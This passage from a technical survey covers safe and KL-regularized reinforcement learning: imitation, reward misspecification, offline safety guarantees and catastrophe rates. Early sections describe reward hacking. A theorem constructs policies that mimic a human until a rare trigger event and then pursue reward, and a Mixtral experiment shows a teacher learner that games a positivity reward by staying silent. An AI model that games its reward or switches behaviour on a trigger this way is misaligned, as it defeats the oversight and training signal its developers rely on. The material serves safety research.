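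This happens because training penalizes a copy heavily for giving low probability to something the human did, but hardly at all for giving some probability to things the human never does. A reward-seeking learner can then exploit that extra probability.

Their main theorem shows that even an ideal copy has this weakness. The copy is a Bayesian imitator that considers every computable policy and gives simpler ones more prior probability. A policy whose shortest program has n bits gets a prior weight of 2 to the power −n. The proof has four steps:

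1. Pick a simple event E that has never happened.
2. For each policy the imitator considers, construct a variant that behaves identically until E happens and pursues reward afterwards. The variant's program is longer by Δ bits, enough to describe E, the reward and the search for a rewarding policy.
3. Before E, the policy and its variant make the same predictions, so no amount of data can favour one over the other. The variants therefore keep at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's belief.
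4. When E happens, the learner switches to pursuing reward. Its KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of its life is at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats.

If Δ were 100, for example, the switch would add at most 69 nats in total, or less than 0.007 nats per action over 10,000 later actions. The human's actual behaviour doesn't appear in the bound.

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent relied on similar variants for its safety, because it did not act while any plausible model predicted disaster. Here the same variants allow a reward-seeking learner to act in ways the human never would.

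More training data barely helps, because it makes some simple events familiar but others are always still to come, such as the clock reaching a round number. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A learner can copy the human without adding to the KL divergence until such an event occurs.

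The theorem shows that such policies exist within the budget, but it doesn't show that training finds them. The ideal imitator can't be computed, and a real network might generalize more safely. The theorem matters for safety only if near-maximal reward leads to bad outcomes, as it does when the reward leaves out burst pipes.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument in 2024 on Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight language model. The learner played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified model played the student. After each student reply, the learner received a reward between 0 and 1, based on another network's score of how positive the reply was. Each episode lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

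With an ordinary KL penalty, the learner either never found a rewarding strategy or found one and then ignored the penalty. The researchers therefore built a policy whose total KL over an episode couldn't exceed a fixed budget. They trained three learners with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and each empty reply counted as neutral, earning a reward of 0.5. Silence also left room for more replies, and the teacher switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. It used much of its budget at the start, after which silence used few nats because the base model assigned high probability to the pattern continuing. With 10 nats, the teacher used almost all of its budget on the same strategy but was only moderately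 successful.

GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the less optimized policy won.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | 85% | 71% |
| Base model against 20 nats | 89% | 96% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82% | 86% |

Doubling the episode to 512 tokens with the same total KL budget halved the average KL per token but didn't make the teacher behave more normally. The teacher gave empty replies about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more often with 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track total KL instead of KL per token.

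They also doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, the learner's KL divergence from real conversations is probably above 10 nats, even though its divergence from the model was at most 10. This is an estimate, because nobody knows the true probabilities of real conversations. The experiment also didn't test the claim that reward-maximizing policies tend to be simple, since silence happened to be both simple and rewarding.

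### Regularizing to a pessimistic copy

Cohen and colleagues propose that the learner stay close to the imitator that requests help from its demonstrator when its models disagree. As long as the true policy is among those it considers, that imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. The ratio of the learner's probability to the imitator's is therefore at least as large as the ratio of the learner's to the demonstrator's, so a learner that stays within a KL budget relative to the imitator also stays within it relative to the demonstrator.

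The learner then can't take actions that the demonstrator never takes, but the KL limit still lets it take rare actions far more often than the demonstrator does. If the demonstrator makes a catastrophic mistake once in a million runs, a limit of 1 nat allows the learner to make it in 9.5 percent of runs. Combining the pessimistic imitator with a quantilizer's bound on the probability ratio would fix this, because no action could be more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the demonstrator.

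Like the imitator, the learner must sometimes ask for help instead of acting. Nobody has tested the proposal on a language model, because computing the imitator exactly is infeasible. Several separately trained networks could approximate the set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where catastrophes are possible, because if all the networks miss the same possibility, the lowest probability they assign is no longer safe to rely on.

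### Copies that are too certain

A policy copied from demonstrations can also be too restrictive. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) studied robots whose actions vary continuously. The reference policy was a network trained on demonstrations to predict an average action and a standard deviation σ. In situations far from any demonstration, σ should have been large because the network had little relevant training data, but it shrank towards zero.

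The KL divergence between two normal distributions includes the term

(difference between their averages)² / 2σ²

If the averages differ by 0.1, this term is 0.5 when σ is 0.1 and 5,000 when σ is 0.001. At the smaller σ, the penalty forces the learner to follow little more than a guess, and its gradients become so large that training is slow and unstable.

Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. This significantly improved learning on simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks. However, a reference policy with a large σ permits almost any action, so the learner has the most freedom in situations least like the demonstrations. To avoid catastrophes, it would be safer for the learner to ask for help or fall back on a known safe action in those situations.

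### Reward errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty is also less reliable when the reward is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the reward as true utility plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

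The proof constructs a policy under which rewards above some level t occur with probability c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward, however large t is. Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy. Making rewards above 1,000 occur once in a thousand answers adds at least 1 to the average, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.013 nats. Making rewards above a million occur once in a million answers also adds at least 1, but the divergence is only about 0.00003 nats. If the probability instead falls as e^(−t), the divergence is about 1 nat in both cases.

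If the large rewards come entirely from errors, true utility stays near its starting level. Kwa and colleagues name this result after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true utility, weakening the penalty can raise true utility without limit.

One study looked for heavy tails in two small open reward models by scoring 30,000 random sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Most of the results looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. The study also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the highest-scoring one 1 percent of the time would diverge from the trusted policy by about 13 nats and gain 0.026 in reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and other reward models may behave differently.

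A light-tailed reward can still be unsafe to optimize, because its errors may depend on true utility. Earlier experiments found that strong optimization against small reward models eventually lowered true performance, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to this dependence. Capping the reward prevents the failure caused by heavy tails but can introduce another error. For example, a trading program with capped rewards receives no extra penalty when a loss goes far beyond the cap.

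### Comparing states as well as actions

The usual KL penalty compares the actions two policies choose in the same situation, but in a long task, small changes in action can lead to very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of an insulin controller that always gives slightly less insulin than the trusted policy. Its actions look similar, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range.

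They instead compare occupancy measures, the discounted shares of steps that each policy spends in each state taking each action. They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = (average density ratio under the new policy) − 1

Chi-squared divergence omits KL's logarithm, so it penalizes large probability ratios much more. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves an inequality which implies that an event with probability ε under the trusted policy has probability at most √(ε(1 + χ²)) under the new one. A quantilizer with q = 0.37 has a chi-squared divergence of 1.72. For a one-in-a-million event, a budget of 1.72 limits the new probability to 0.16 percent. This is far below the 9.5 percent limit from KL, but still about 600 times the quantilizer's own limit.

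Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee about average return. Suppose the reward used in training has a correlation of c with the true reward across the trusted policy's states and actions. Measuring each reward in its own standard deviations under the trusted policy, they show that

true gain ≥ (1/c) × ( measured gain − √((1 − c²)χ²) )

The square root accounts for the part of the measured reward that is unrelated to the true reward. That part averages zero under the trusted policy, and a shift of size χ² can raise the average by at most √χ² standard deviations. Penalizing only differences between action distributions can't guarantee such a bound in general.

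The table shows true rewards from their experiments, in which the training reward was deliberately flawed. Each figure is the median of five runs.

| Task | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
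| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Penalizing occupancy instead of actions made the largest difference in insulin control, where the action penalty failed to improve on the trusted policy. The two penalties are the same for a language model that gives a single answer, so the last row compares only KL with chi-squared, and the difference is small. The figures use the best penalty strength for each method, judged by the true reward, which an operator wouldn't know.

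Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, optimize instead for the worst true reward with the given correlation. This gives a tighter guarantee:

true gain ≥ c × (measured gain) − √(1 − c²) × √( χ² − (measured gain)² )

With a correlation of 0.8, a measured gain of 0.9 and χ² = 1, the earlier formula guarantees a true gain of 0.38 standard deviations and the new one guarantees 0.46. In experiments, the new method also had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

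Both guarantees assume that the learner reaches only state-action pairs that the trusted policy also reaches. Neither algorithm can enforce this exactly, because occupancy ratios are unknown in large tasks. A second network estimates them by learning to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier method still visited some pairs that the trusted policy never reached, because its second network had not trained enough to give those pairs a high enough ratio.

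Longer training significantly reduced these visits. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, the second network flagged no such visits for any method, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have failed to detect rare events. If so, a penalty based on its estimates would also miss them.

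## What guarantees about average return say about rare catastrophes

Most of the guarantees described so far concern average return, which can rise even as catastrophes become more common, as in the example of the pump's seal. To see how many more catastrophes such a guarantee allows, suppose a decision earns u on average if nothing goes wrong, and a catastrophe happens with probability p and counts as −C. The value is then

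V = (1 − p)u − pC

A guarantee that the new policy is at most ζ worse than the baseline therefore lets the probability of catastrophe rise by about

(rise in u + ζ) / C

Each seal failure, which happens once in 5,000 large ventings, counts as −100. Even with ζ = 0, the gain of 0.07 from always venting a lot would offset about 7 more failures in 10,000 decisions, which would raise the failure rate to 13 times the baseline's. The new policy's true rate is only 3.4 times the baseline's. With failures included, its average return is 0.58, compared with 0.52 for the baseline. The penalty would have to exceed about 500 for the baseline to have the higher average return.

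A definition of catastrophe can have the same gap. Marklund and colleagues measure performance as expected return and place it on a scale between the value with no agent and an "orthogonal value", the value of a world that unfolds independently of human preferences. If the value with no agent is 0 and the orthogonal value is −100, an agent with a 1 percent chance of −100 and a 99 percent chance of 2 scores 0.98, so its performance doesn't count as harmful.

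### The price of a large penalty

A larger penalty also makes the guarantees require more data. The error term in SPIBB's theorem is proportional to V_max/√N∧, where V_max is the largest possible size of a return. If ordinary returns are at most 1 and a catastrophe counts as −100, V_max rises from 1 to 100, and keeping the same ζ takes 10,000 times as many observations. For the pump at ζ = 0.02, the threshold N∧ rises from about 24,000 to about 240 million.

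Bounds that use the sample variance need fewer samples. A log without catastrophes has a small variance, so only the term proportional to the range grows, and the required number of samples rises about 100-fold.

The penalty also has an erratic effect on the learner's estimates. About 94 percent of the time, 290 large ventings include no seal failure, so the estimated average payoff is 0.60 whatever the penalty is. If the log contains one failure, the estimate drops to 0.25 and the learner stops choosing large ventings, although their true average of 0.58 is higher than the 0.50 for small ones.

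### The rule of three

Counting catastrophes directly takes less data than bounding a return that includes them. Suppose a policy causes a catastrophe with probability p in each episode, independently of the others. The chance of n episodes without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This falls to 5 percent when pn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. After n episodes without a catastrophe, the 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore

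p ≤ 3/n

If a baseline has completed 10,000 episodes without a catastrophe, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3 in 10,000 on its catastrophe rate. Showing that the rate is below one in a million with the same confidence would take about 3 million episodes without a catastrophe.

The limit is looser for a new policy. If no episode is more than ten times as likely under the new policy as under the baseline, the limit is ten times as high, or 3 in 1,000. The catastrophe rate rises by the full factor of ten only if every catastrophe happens in episodes that became ten times as likely. Lowering the new policy's limit to 3 in 10,000 would take 100,000 clean episodes from the baseline.

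The factor of ten applies to whole episodes. If an episode has ten decisions, each decision can become only 1.26 times as likely, which would let the pump's controller raise the probability of venting a lot from 0.29 to about 0.37. A policy that always vents a lot has a ratio of about 238,000 per episode, so the resulting limit is above 1 and rules out nothing.

### Safety as a separate objective

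One way to prevent higher output from offsetting more catastrophes is to give a separate guarantee for each. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the log records several rewards, such as one that measures output and another that is −1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The user chooses how to weight them, and the algorithm maximizes the weighted sum. But it considers only policies that, according to the estimated model, do at least as well as the baseline on every reward in every state. It also limits changes to uncertain actions using Soft-SPIBB's budget ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss on each reward relative to the baseline is then at most εV_max/(1 − γ).

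The error bounds grow slowly as rewards are added, with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Satija and colleagues also show that constraining only the weighted sum doesn't prevent harm on the individual rewards.

A separate objective doesn't make rare events easier to measure. The catastrophe reward has a range of only 1, but its tolerance must be as small as the catastrophe rates that matter. SPIBB's bound requires as many observations for a tolerance of 0.0002 on a range of 1 as for a tolerance of 0.02 on a range of 100. As with the Seldonian tests, the constraint excludes no policies if the log contains no catastrophes.

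### Disabling risky actions with a shield

Galesloot and colleagues use knowledge that the log may lack. Their method builds a "shield", a rule that disables risky actions, and then runs SPIBB on the actions that remain:

1. List the unsafe states, the target states and every transition that is possible. The probabilities can be unknown.
2. Estimate each transition's probability from the log, and put an interval around it.
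3. For each action, find the transition probabilities within the intervals that make failure most likely. Failure means not reaching a target state, or entering an unsafe state first. Assume that the learner acts as safely as possible after this action.
4. Disable the action if its worst-case probability of failure reaches a threshold θ.

The half-width of each interval is

√( ln(2/δ′) / (2N(s, a)) )

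where δ′ is the permitted failure probability of all the intervals together, divided by the number of transitions.

Suppose each of the pump's five actions either bursts the pipe or doesn't, which gives ten transitions. Dividing a total failure probability of 0.1 equally among them gives δ′ = 0.01. No recorded action burst the pipe, so if the observed frequencies serve as estimates, the worst plausible chance of a burst is the half-width of the interval. This is 6 percent for venting a little, 10 percent for venting a lot and 51 percent for bypass. At θ = 0.2, the shield permits both kinds of venting and disables the other actions. At θ = 0.01, it disables all five, and an action would need about 26,000 records without a burst to be permitted. Galesloot and colleagues chose this formula for its simplicity and note that tighter intervals exist. With an exact interval for a proportion, which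 follows the same logic as the rule of three, an action would need only about 530 such records.

Their theorem states that, with high probability, every permitted action has a true failure probability of at most θ if the learner acts as safely as possible afterwards. The policy may not act that safely, and the shield does not count risks already taken. For example, a robot might choose at each of 100 steps between a safe detour and a shortcut with a 0.9 percent risk of failure. With θ = 0.01, the shield permits every shortcut, but a robot that takes all of them fails about 60 percent of the time.

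The experiments covered four tasks, with 1,000 repetitions for each log size. Three had between 26 and 64 states and used θ = 0.2. The fourth, a simplified Pacman with about 118,000 states, used θ = 0.01. Shielding helped most when data were scarce. In Pacman, the worst 1 percent of shielded policies did better than the average unshielded policy at every log size. In Frozen Lake, where the learner crosses slippery ice with holes in it, a negative value would indicate some chance of falling in, and shielded policies almost never had one. Shielded policies trained on small logs avoided the holes but also failed to reach the goal.

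"Worst 1 percent" here means the ten worst policies out of 1,000, each judged by its average return, so it doesn't directly measure any one policy's worst episodes. A threshold of 0.2 is far too high for a real plant. With a fixed threshold, the shielded baseline got worse on some tasks as the log grew, because narrower intervals allowed more of the risky actions.

### Learning from cost labels

A larger body of work assumes that the log records a cost as well as a reward for each step. The learner maximizes expected return while keeping the expected total cost of an episode below a limit. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard benchmark, DSRL, which contains more than 75,000 recorded episodes from 38 simulated tasks. In these tasks, robots avoid hazards or obey speed limits, and cars drive through traffic.

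Many of the methods add costs to an offline algorithm through a Lagrange multiplier λ. The learner maximizes reward minus λ times cost, and λ rises when the estimated cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces O3SRL, which instead repeatedly picks λ from five fixed values, favouring those that have best restrained the policy, and trains TD3+BC on the combined reward. O3SRL avoids estimating the cost by off-policy evaluation, which is often unstable.

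The table's reward and cost columns show averages over the largest group of tasks in the 2023 benchmark, with the cost limit scaled to 1. The last column shows on how many of eight tasks each method stayed within a much stricter cost limit in tests by Chemingui and colleagues.

| Method | How it works | Reward | Cost | Tasks within strict limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | Clones only the episodes within the limit | 0.27 | 0.60 | 1 |
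| BEAR-Lag | Constrains the policy and adjusts λ | 0.40 | 2.06 | 1 |
| CPQ | Treats unrecorded actions as unsafe | 0.36 | 3.15 | 5 |
| COptiDICE | Reweights the logged states and actions | 0.23 | 1.54 | 1 |
| CDT | Predicts actions from a desired return and cost | 0.48 | 1.01 | 2 |
| FISOR | Seeks policies with no violations at all | – | – | 6 |
| O3SRL | Chooses λ from a few fixed values | – | – | 8 |

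Liu and colleagues attribute the erratic results of methods that learn values to small estimation errors, which rarely matter much in ordinary offline learning. Under a cost limit, slightly underestimating the cost removes the penalty and makes the policy too risky, while overestimating it makes the policy too cautious. CPQ's costs were 12.5 times the limit on one task and near zero on the driving tasks, where it also earned almost no reward.

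Even O3SRL, which got a perfect score, had a training run that exceeded the cost limit. On one drone task, its average cost over three runs was 0.68, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Costs can't be negative, so one run must have averaged about twice the limit and the other two close to zero.

Improving the training data has worked well. Few logged episodes use exactly the full cost allowance, so a model like CDT, which takes the remaining allowance as input, gets little training at the setting it will face in operation. In *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) train such a model after discarding every episode over the limit and relabeling the rest as if each had started with the full allowance. The resulting policies stayed within the limit on 35 of the 38 tasks.

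The method in *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) learns from comparisons of which of two short clips is safer, rather than from a cost for every step. It scores whole episodes and clones the safest. It then uses 200 yes-or-no judgements of whether an episode exceeded its cost budget to certify, with 90% confidence, that at most a quarter of the selected episodes exceeded theirs. If the evidence is too weak, it issues no certificate. On 15 DSRL tasks, it certified only 4 selections, but its policies kept their average cost within budget on 12. CDT, CPQ and COptiDICE, which use a cost for every step, did so on 5, 4 and 2.

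A certificate for the training data doesn't carry over to the policy cloned from it. On a swimming task, 14.5 percent of the selected episodes were over budget, but the cloned policy's average cost was 59 against a budget of 20. Using the exact form of the calculation behind the rule of three, Haroon and Fleming put the chance that an episode goes over budget at up to 22 percent for their method across all 15 tasks. The figure for cloning only episodes known to be within budget was 24 percent.

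The usual tests also include too few episodes to detect rare failures. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows the common protocol of three training runs with 20 test episodes each. Twenty episodes without a failure from one policy rule out only failure rates above about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

A log can contain labelled violations only if they have already happened. In DSRL, simulated learners committed them, so nobody was hurt. A real plant can't collect examples of burst pipes harmlessly, but it could label milder warning signs, such as pressure above 8 bar. The learner can then avoid bursts only as reliably as those signs predict them.

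*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) replaces the labels with two sets of demonstrations, one from a careful expert and one from an effective expert who may break safety rules. The learner imitates the effective expert as closely as it can while using only states and actions that the careful expert also reaches. If the effective expert vents a lot half the time and closes the valve fast the other half, and the careful expert never closes it fast, the learner always vents a lot. How often the learner takes each permitted action depends on the effective expert, so the careful expert's low output doesn't hold the learner back. The safety theorem covers an ideal learner that satisfies this constraint exactly. In practice, a trained classifier has to estimate which actions the careful expert might take.

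### Objectives for the worst outcomes

Another approach replaces the average with a measure of bad outcomes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. Suppose each pump decision is an episode, ordinary payoffs are 0 or 1, and a seal failure counts as −100. With α = 1 percent, always venting a lot has a CVaR of −2, because one in 50 of the worst 1 percent of episodes is a failure and the rest earn 0. If venting a little never damages the seal, its CVaR is 0. Venting a little is therefore better by CVaR, even though venting a lot has the higher average return.

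Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, criticize offline methods that apply a risk measure separately at every step. The worst tenth of outcomes from a later state may have little to do with the worst tenth of whole episodes. Assuming bad luck at every step can also be far too cautious, since ten independent steps all fall in their worst tenth only once in ten billion episodes. Their method applies the measure to the whole episode. Because CVaR ignores everything outside the tail, the method also allows a mixture of CVaR and the ordinary average. In their tests, the method did better than earlier risk-sensitive methods.

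Tail objectives make the shortage of data worse. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that the outcomes that determine CVaR are the ones a learner observes least often. The worst 1 percent of the pump's 290 large ventings is about three records, which most likely show payoffs of 0 and no failure. *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the objective as pessimism over distributions compatible with the data. At α = 1 percent, this pessimism can make bad outcomes up to 100 times as likely as they are in the log, but an outcome that never appears in the log still has a probability of zero.

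### Causes of failure that the log doesn't show

All of these methods can fail if the baseline was safe for a reason that nobody recorded. Suppose the operator can hear a worn seal hiss and never vents a lot when he hears it. The seal is worn at one decision in ten, and venting a lot when it is worn makes it fail one time in 50. If the log records only the pressure, venting a lot looks perfectly safe no matter how many records there are. But a policy that always vents a lot would cause a failure about once in 500 decisions.

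Even copying the operator's recorded frequencies would be dangerous. The copy vents a lot 29 percent of the time whether or not the seal is hissing, so it causes a failure about once in 1,700 decisions, while the operator causes none. The copy's density ratio is 1 in the recorded data, but its true ratio is infinite because the operator never vents a lot with a worn seal. Falling back on the baseline is therefore safe only if the actual operator, who can hear the hiss, makes the decision. Satija and colleagues exclude such partly observed problems, and environments that change over time, from their guarantees.

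The new policy can change the environment. Suppose a seal wears out after 10,000 large ventings, the pump makes 20,000 decisions a year, and the plant replaces the seal every year. The baseline makes 5,800 large ventings a year, so the plant replaces its seals before they wear out. A policy that always makes large ventings wears out the seal in six months. Monitoring after deployment can catch such changes, but only recent records count as evidence about the current plant. If the last 1,000 episodes passed without a catastrophe, they support an upper limit on the catastrophe rate no lower than 3 in 1,000.

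The baseline may also never have been safe. A plant that suffers a catastrophe may close and leave no log, so the remaining logs come from plants that were lucky enough to avoid one. Of 1,000 plants with a true catastrophe rate of 5 in 10,000 episodes, about 7 would complete 10,000 episodes without a catastrophe. For all 7, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3 in 10,000, which is below the true rate.

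Galesloot and colleagues' shield removes the need to assume a safe baseline, because it also disables the baseline's own risky actions. It divides the probability of the disabled actions equally among the permitted ones, which can include actions the baseline never took. If an engineer forgot to list a burst pipe as a possible result of closing the valve fast, the shield could permit closing it fast even if the data contained no record of that action.

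## How far a policy can improve on a fixed set of data

Closing the pump's valve slowly would earn 0.35 more per decision than venting a lot, the best action a cautious learner can find in the log. No offline method can safely recover that gain. A learner can still make large improvements of other kinds from a fixed log by combining the best parts of different runs or removing the demonstrators' occasional mistakes.

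### Two pumps with the same log

Pump A is the pump described so far. Pump B is identical except that the outcomes of closing the valve slowly and closing it fast are swapped. Both pumps produce the same logs, so a learner that sees only the logs closes the valve slowly with probability x and fast with probability y on either pump.

Suppose a method must keep the chance of a burst at or below η per decision, whichever pump it controls. Closing slowly bursts pump B, so x can be at most η. Closing fast bursts pump A, so y can be at most η too. If a burst earns 0, the expected gain on pump A over always venting a lot is

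0.35x − 0.60y ≤ 0.35η

The same limit holds on pump B. With η at one in a million, the method gives up almost all of the gain on both pumps. Capturing half of the gain on pump A would require x to be at least one half, and the same policy would then burst pump B on at least half of its decisions.

This argument doesn't depend on the learner's algorithm, its computing power or the length of the log. It fails only if something outside the log, such as an engineer's knowledge of the valve, a mentor's answer or a new trial, rules out one of the pumps.

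A log can also miss situations by chance. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, prove that even if a flawless expert produced the log, some task leaves any given learner with an expected shortfall of at least about

|S|H/N

Here H is the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ), N is the number of records, and returns lie between 0 and 1. The loss comes from states missing from the log, where the learner can only guess. With 25 states, a horizon of 100 and 10,000 records, the formula gives 0.25, ignoring a constant.

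### Joining parts of different runs

A learner can do better than every run in its log without trying anything new. Suppose the log contains two truck journeys from a depot to a factory, and both cross the same bridge.

| Journey | Minutes to the bridge | Minutes from the bridge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First logged journey | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Second logged journey | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Combined journey | 10 | 15 | 25 |

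For example, a dataset might contain two journeys that cross the same bridge, one taking 45 minutes and the other 50. One journey has the faster road to the bridge, which takes 10 minutes, and the other has the faster road onward, which takes 15. A method that learns values works backwards from the destination. It learns that the trip can be finished in 15 minutes from the bridge, so taking the fast road there gives a total of 25. Researchers call it stitching when a method combines parts of different journeys like this. A policy that clones both journeys picks each half at random and averages 47.5 minutes, and a policy that clones only the better journey takes 45.

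The advantage grows with the number of stages. Suppose a journey has ten stages, each with a fast and a slow road, and drivers choose between them at random. Only one journey in 1,024 takes the fast road every time, so a log of 100 journeys has about a 91 percent chance of containing none. But the log contains about 50 records of each fast road, enough for a value-learning method to find the best route.

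Levine and colleagues describe a similar possibility for robots that reuse data from old tasks. A robot with records of cooking one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers might learn to cook a soup with onions and carrots.

Stitching is only safe if the recorded state includes everything that matters later. Suppose the first driver took a quick route to the bridge that required hard braking down a hill, then took a gentle road. The second driver arrived with cool brakes and took a steep road down. The combined journey sends a truck with hot brakes down the steep road, which neither driver did. If the log includes brake temperature, the two arrivals at the bridge are different states, and the data don't support joining the two journeys there. If the log omits it, every step of the dangerous journey looks well supported.

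### When offline learning beats cloning

Kumar and colleagues also compared the guarantees for cloning and for conservative offline reinforcement learning. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall from the best policy is at most

- cloning: (C* − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N
- conservative learning: √(C*|S|H/N) + C*|S|H/N

With 25 states, a horizon of 100, a million records and a coverage coefficient C* of 1 (meaning the log comes from the best policy itself), the bound is 0.0025 for cloning and 0.053 for the conservative learner. If C* rises to 1.01, cloning's bound rises to 0.50, while the conservative learner's hardly changes. More data can't reduce the first term of cloning's bound, because a perfect copy still repeats the expert's mistakes.

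Offline reinforcement learning can also outperform cloning on expert data if only a few states are critical. A robot can approach an object in many ways and still pick it up, but it has to be careful when it grips. Rewards help the learner find good enough actions in the easy states, whereas cloning tries to reproduce the expert's exact choice everywhere. This advantage disappears when every state is critical, as on a path along a cliff. Tasks in which any step could cause a catastrophe are more like this second case.

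Kumar and colleagues used conservative Q-learning (CQL) as the offline method in their experiments. A cloned policy can serve as a rough stand-in for the policy that produced the data. The table gives scores in percent, averaged over three training runs. The "noisy" logs were as large as the expert logs but included failed attempts.

| Task | Cloning, expert log | CQL untuned, expert log | CQL tuned, expert log | CQL, noisy log |
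|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer and grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
| Hammer (human demonstrations) | 71.0 | 62.5 | 78.1 | – |
| Door (human demonstrations) | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 | – |
| Medium maze | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 | – |
| Large maze | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |

Untuned CQL was mostly worse than cloning. Tuning it using only the logs reversed this on most tasks, even though cloning had the advantage of being scored at its best checkpoint. The noisy logs made a much larger difference than the tuning. They included what happens after a mistake and how to recover, which a flawless expert never demonstrates.

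Deliberately adding noise to an expert's actions is itself exploration. Failed attempts do no harm in a simulator, but in a plant this noise is acceptable only where an engineer already knows that the possible mistakes are recoverable.

### Several small steps

Kumar and colleagues found that a single step of policy improvement did significantly worse than full offline reinforcement learning on noisy Atari logs. Choi and colleagues, whose chains of policies each stay close to the one before, show one reason why a second step can help. Take a policy with two adjustable settings, x and y, that both start at 1, and suppose the learner wants to minimize ½(x² + 2y²). A single step of size h, with a penalty for moving away from the start, always lands on

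x = 1/(1 + h), y = 1/(1 + 2h)

Two steps of size 1 give x = 1/4 and y = 1/9. A single step that brings x to 1/4 leaves y at 1/7, so no single step reaches the same policy, whatever its size h.

This result concerns which policies a learner can reach, and it doesn't show that a learner can use small steps to find gains in actions the data don't support. The guarantee for these chains depends on the error in the value estimate and assumes that the estimate stays fixed along the whole chain, but in the main experiments the estimate kept changing during training. The last policy in a chain of four was also typically about 1.4 times as far from the recorded actions as the first, so it relied more heavily on values that couldn't be checked against the log.

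The experiments don't establish why longer chains often scored better. When Choi and colleagues tied the later policies to the first one instead of to their immediate predecessors, the average score barely changed. Tying each policy to its predecessor scored 25 points higher on one task and 33 points lower on another. They also chose the best total step size on two simulated robots and tested it on a third. The chain of four averaged 78.4, compared with 74.8 for the single step, but the chain did worse on one of the three robots.

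Choi and colleagues don't report how the policies behind the D4RL logs scored, so we can't tell from most of these averages how far learning improved on the data. The expert logs are an exception, because the policy behind them should score about 100. On two of those logs, the performance of one variant of the method collapsed with longer chains, falling below what copying the data would have achieved, even though a single step still did well at the same setting.

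### Outvoting the demonstrators

Cloning can sometimes outperform the people it copies, even without rewards. But Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that a perfect copy of several experts' combined behaviour can't outperform the best expert if each expert labels an equal share of the same situations. The copy's expected reward is then the average of the experts' rewards, which can't exceed the highest of them.

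The result changes if the copy always takes the action to which it assigns the highest probability. Suppose three operators face three kinds of situation with four possible actions. Each operator is perfect in one kind of situation and guesses at random in the other two, so each is right half the time. In every situation, the right action accounts for half of the records and each wrong action for a sixth. The copy is therefore always right if it picks the most frequent action, compared with half the time if it samples from these frequencies.

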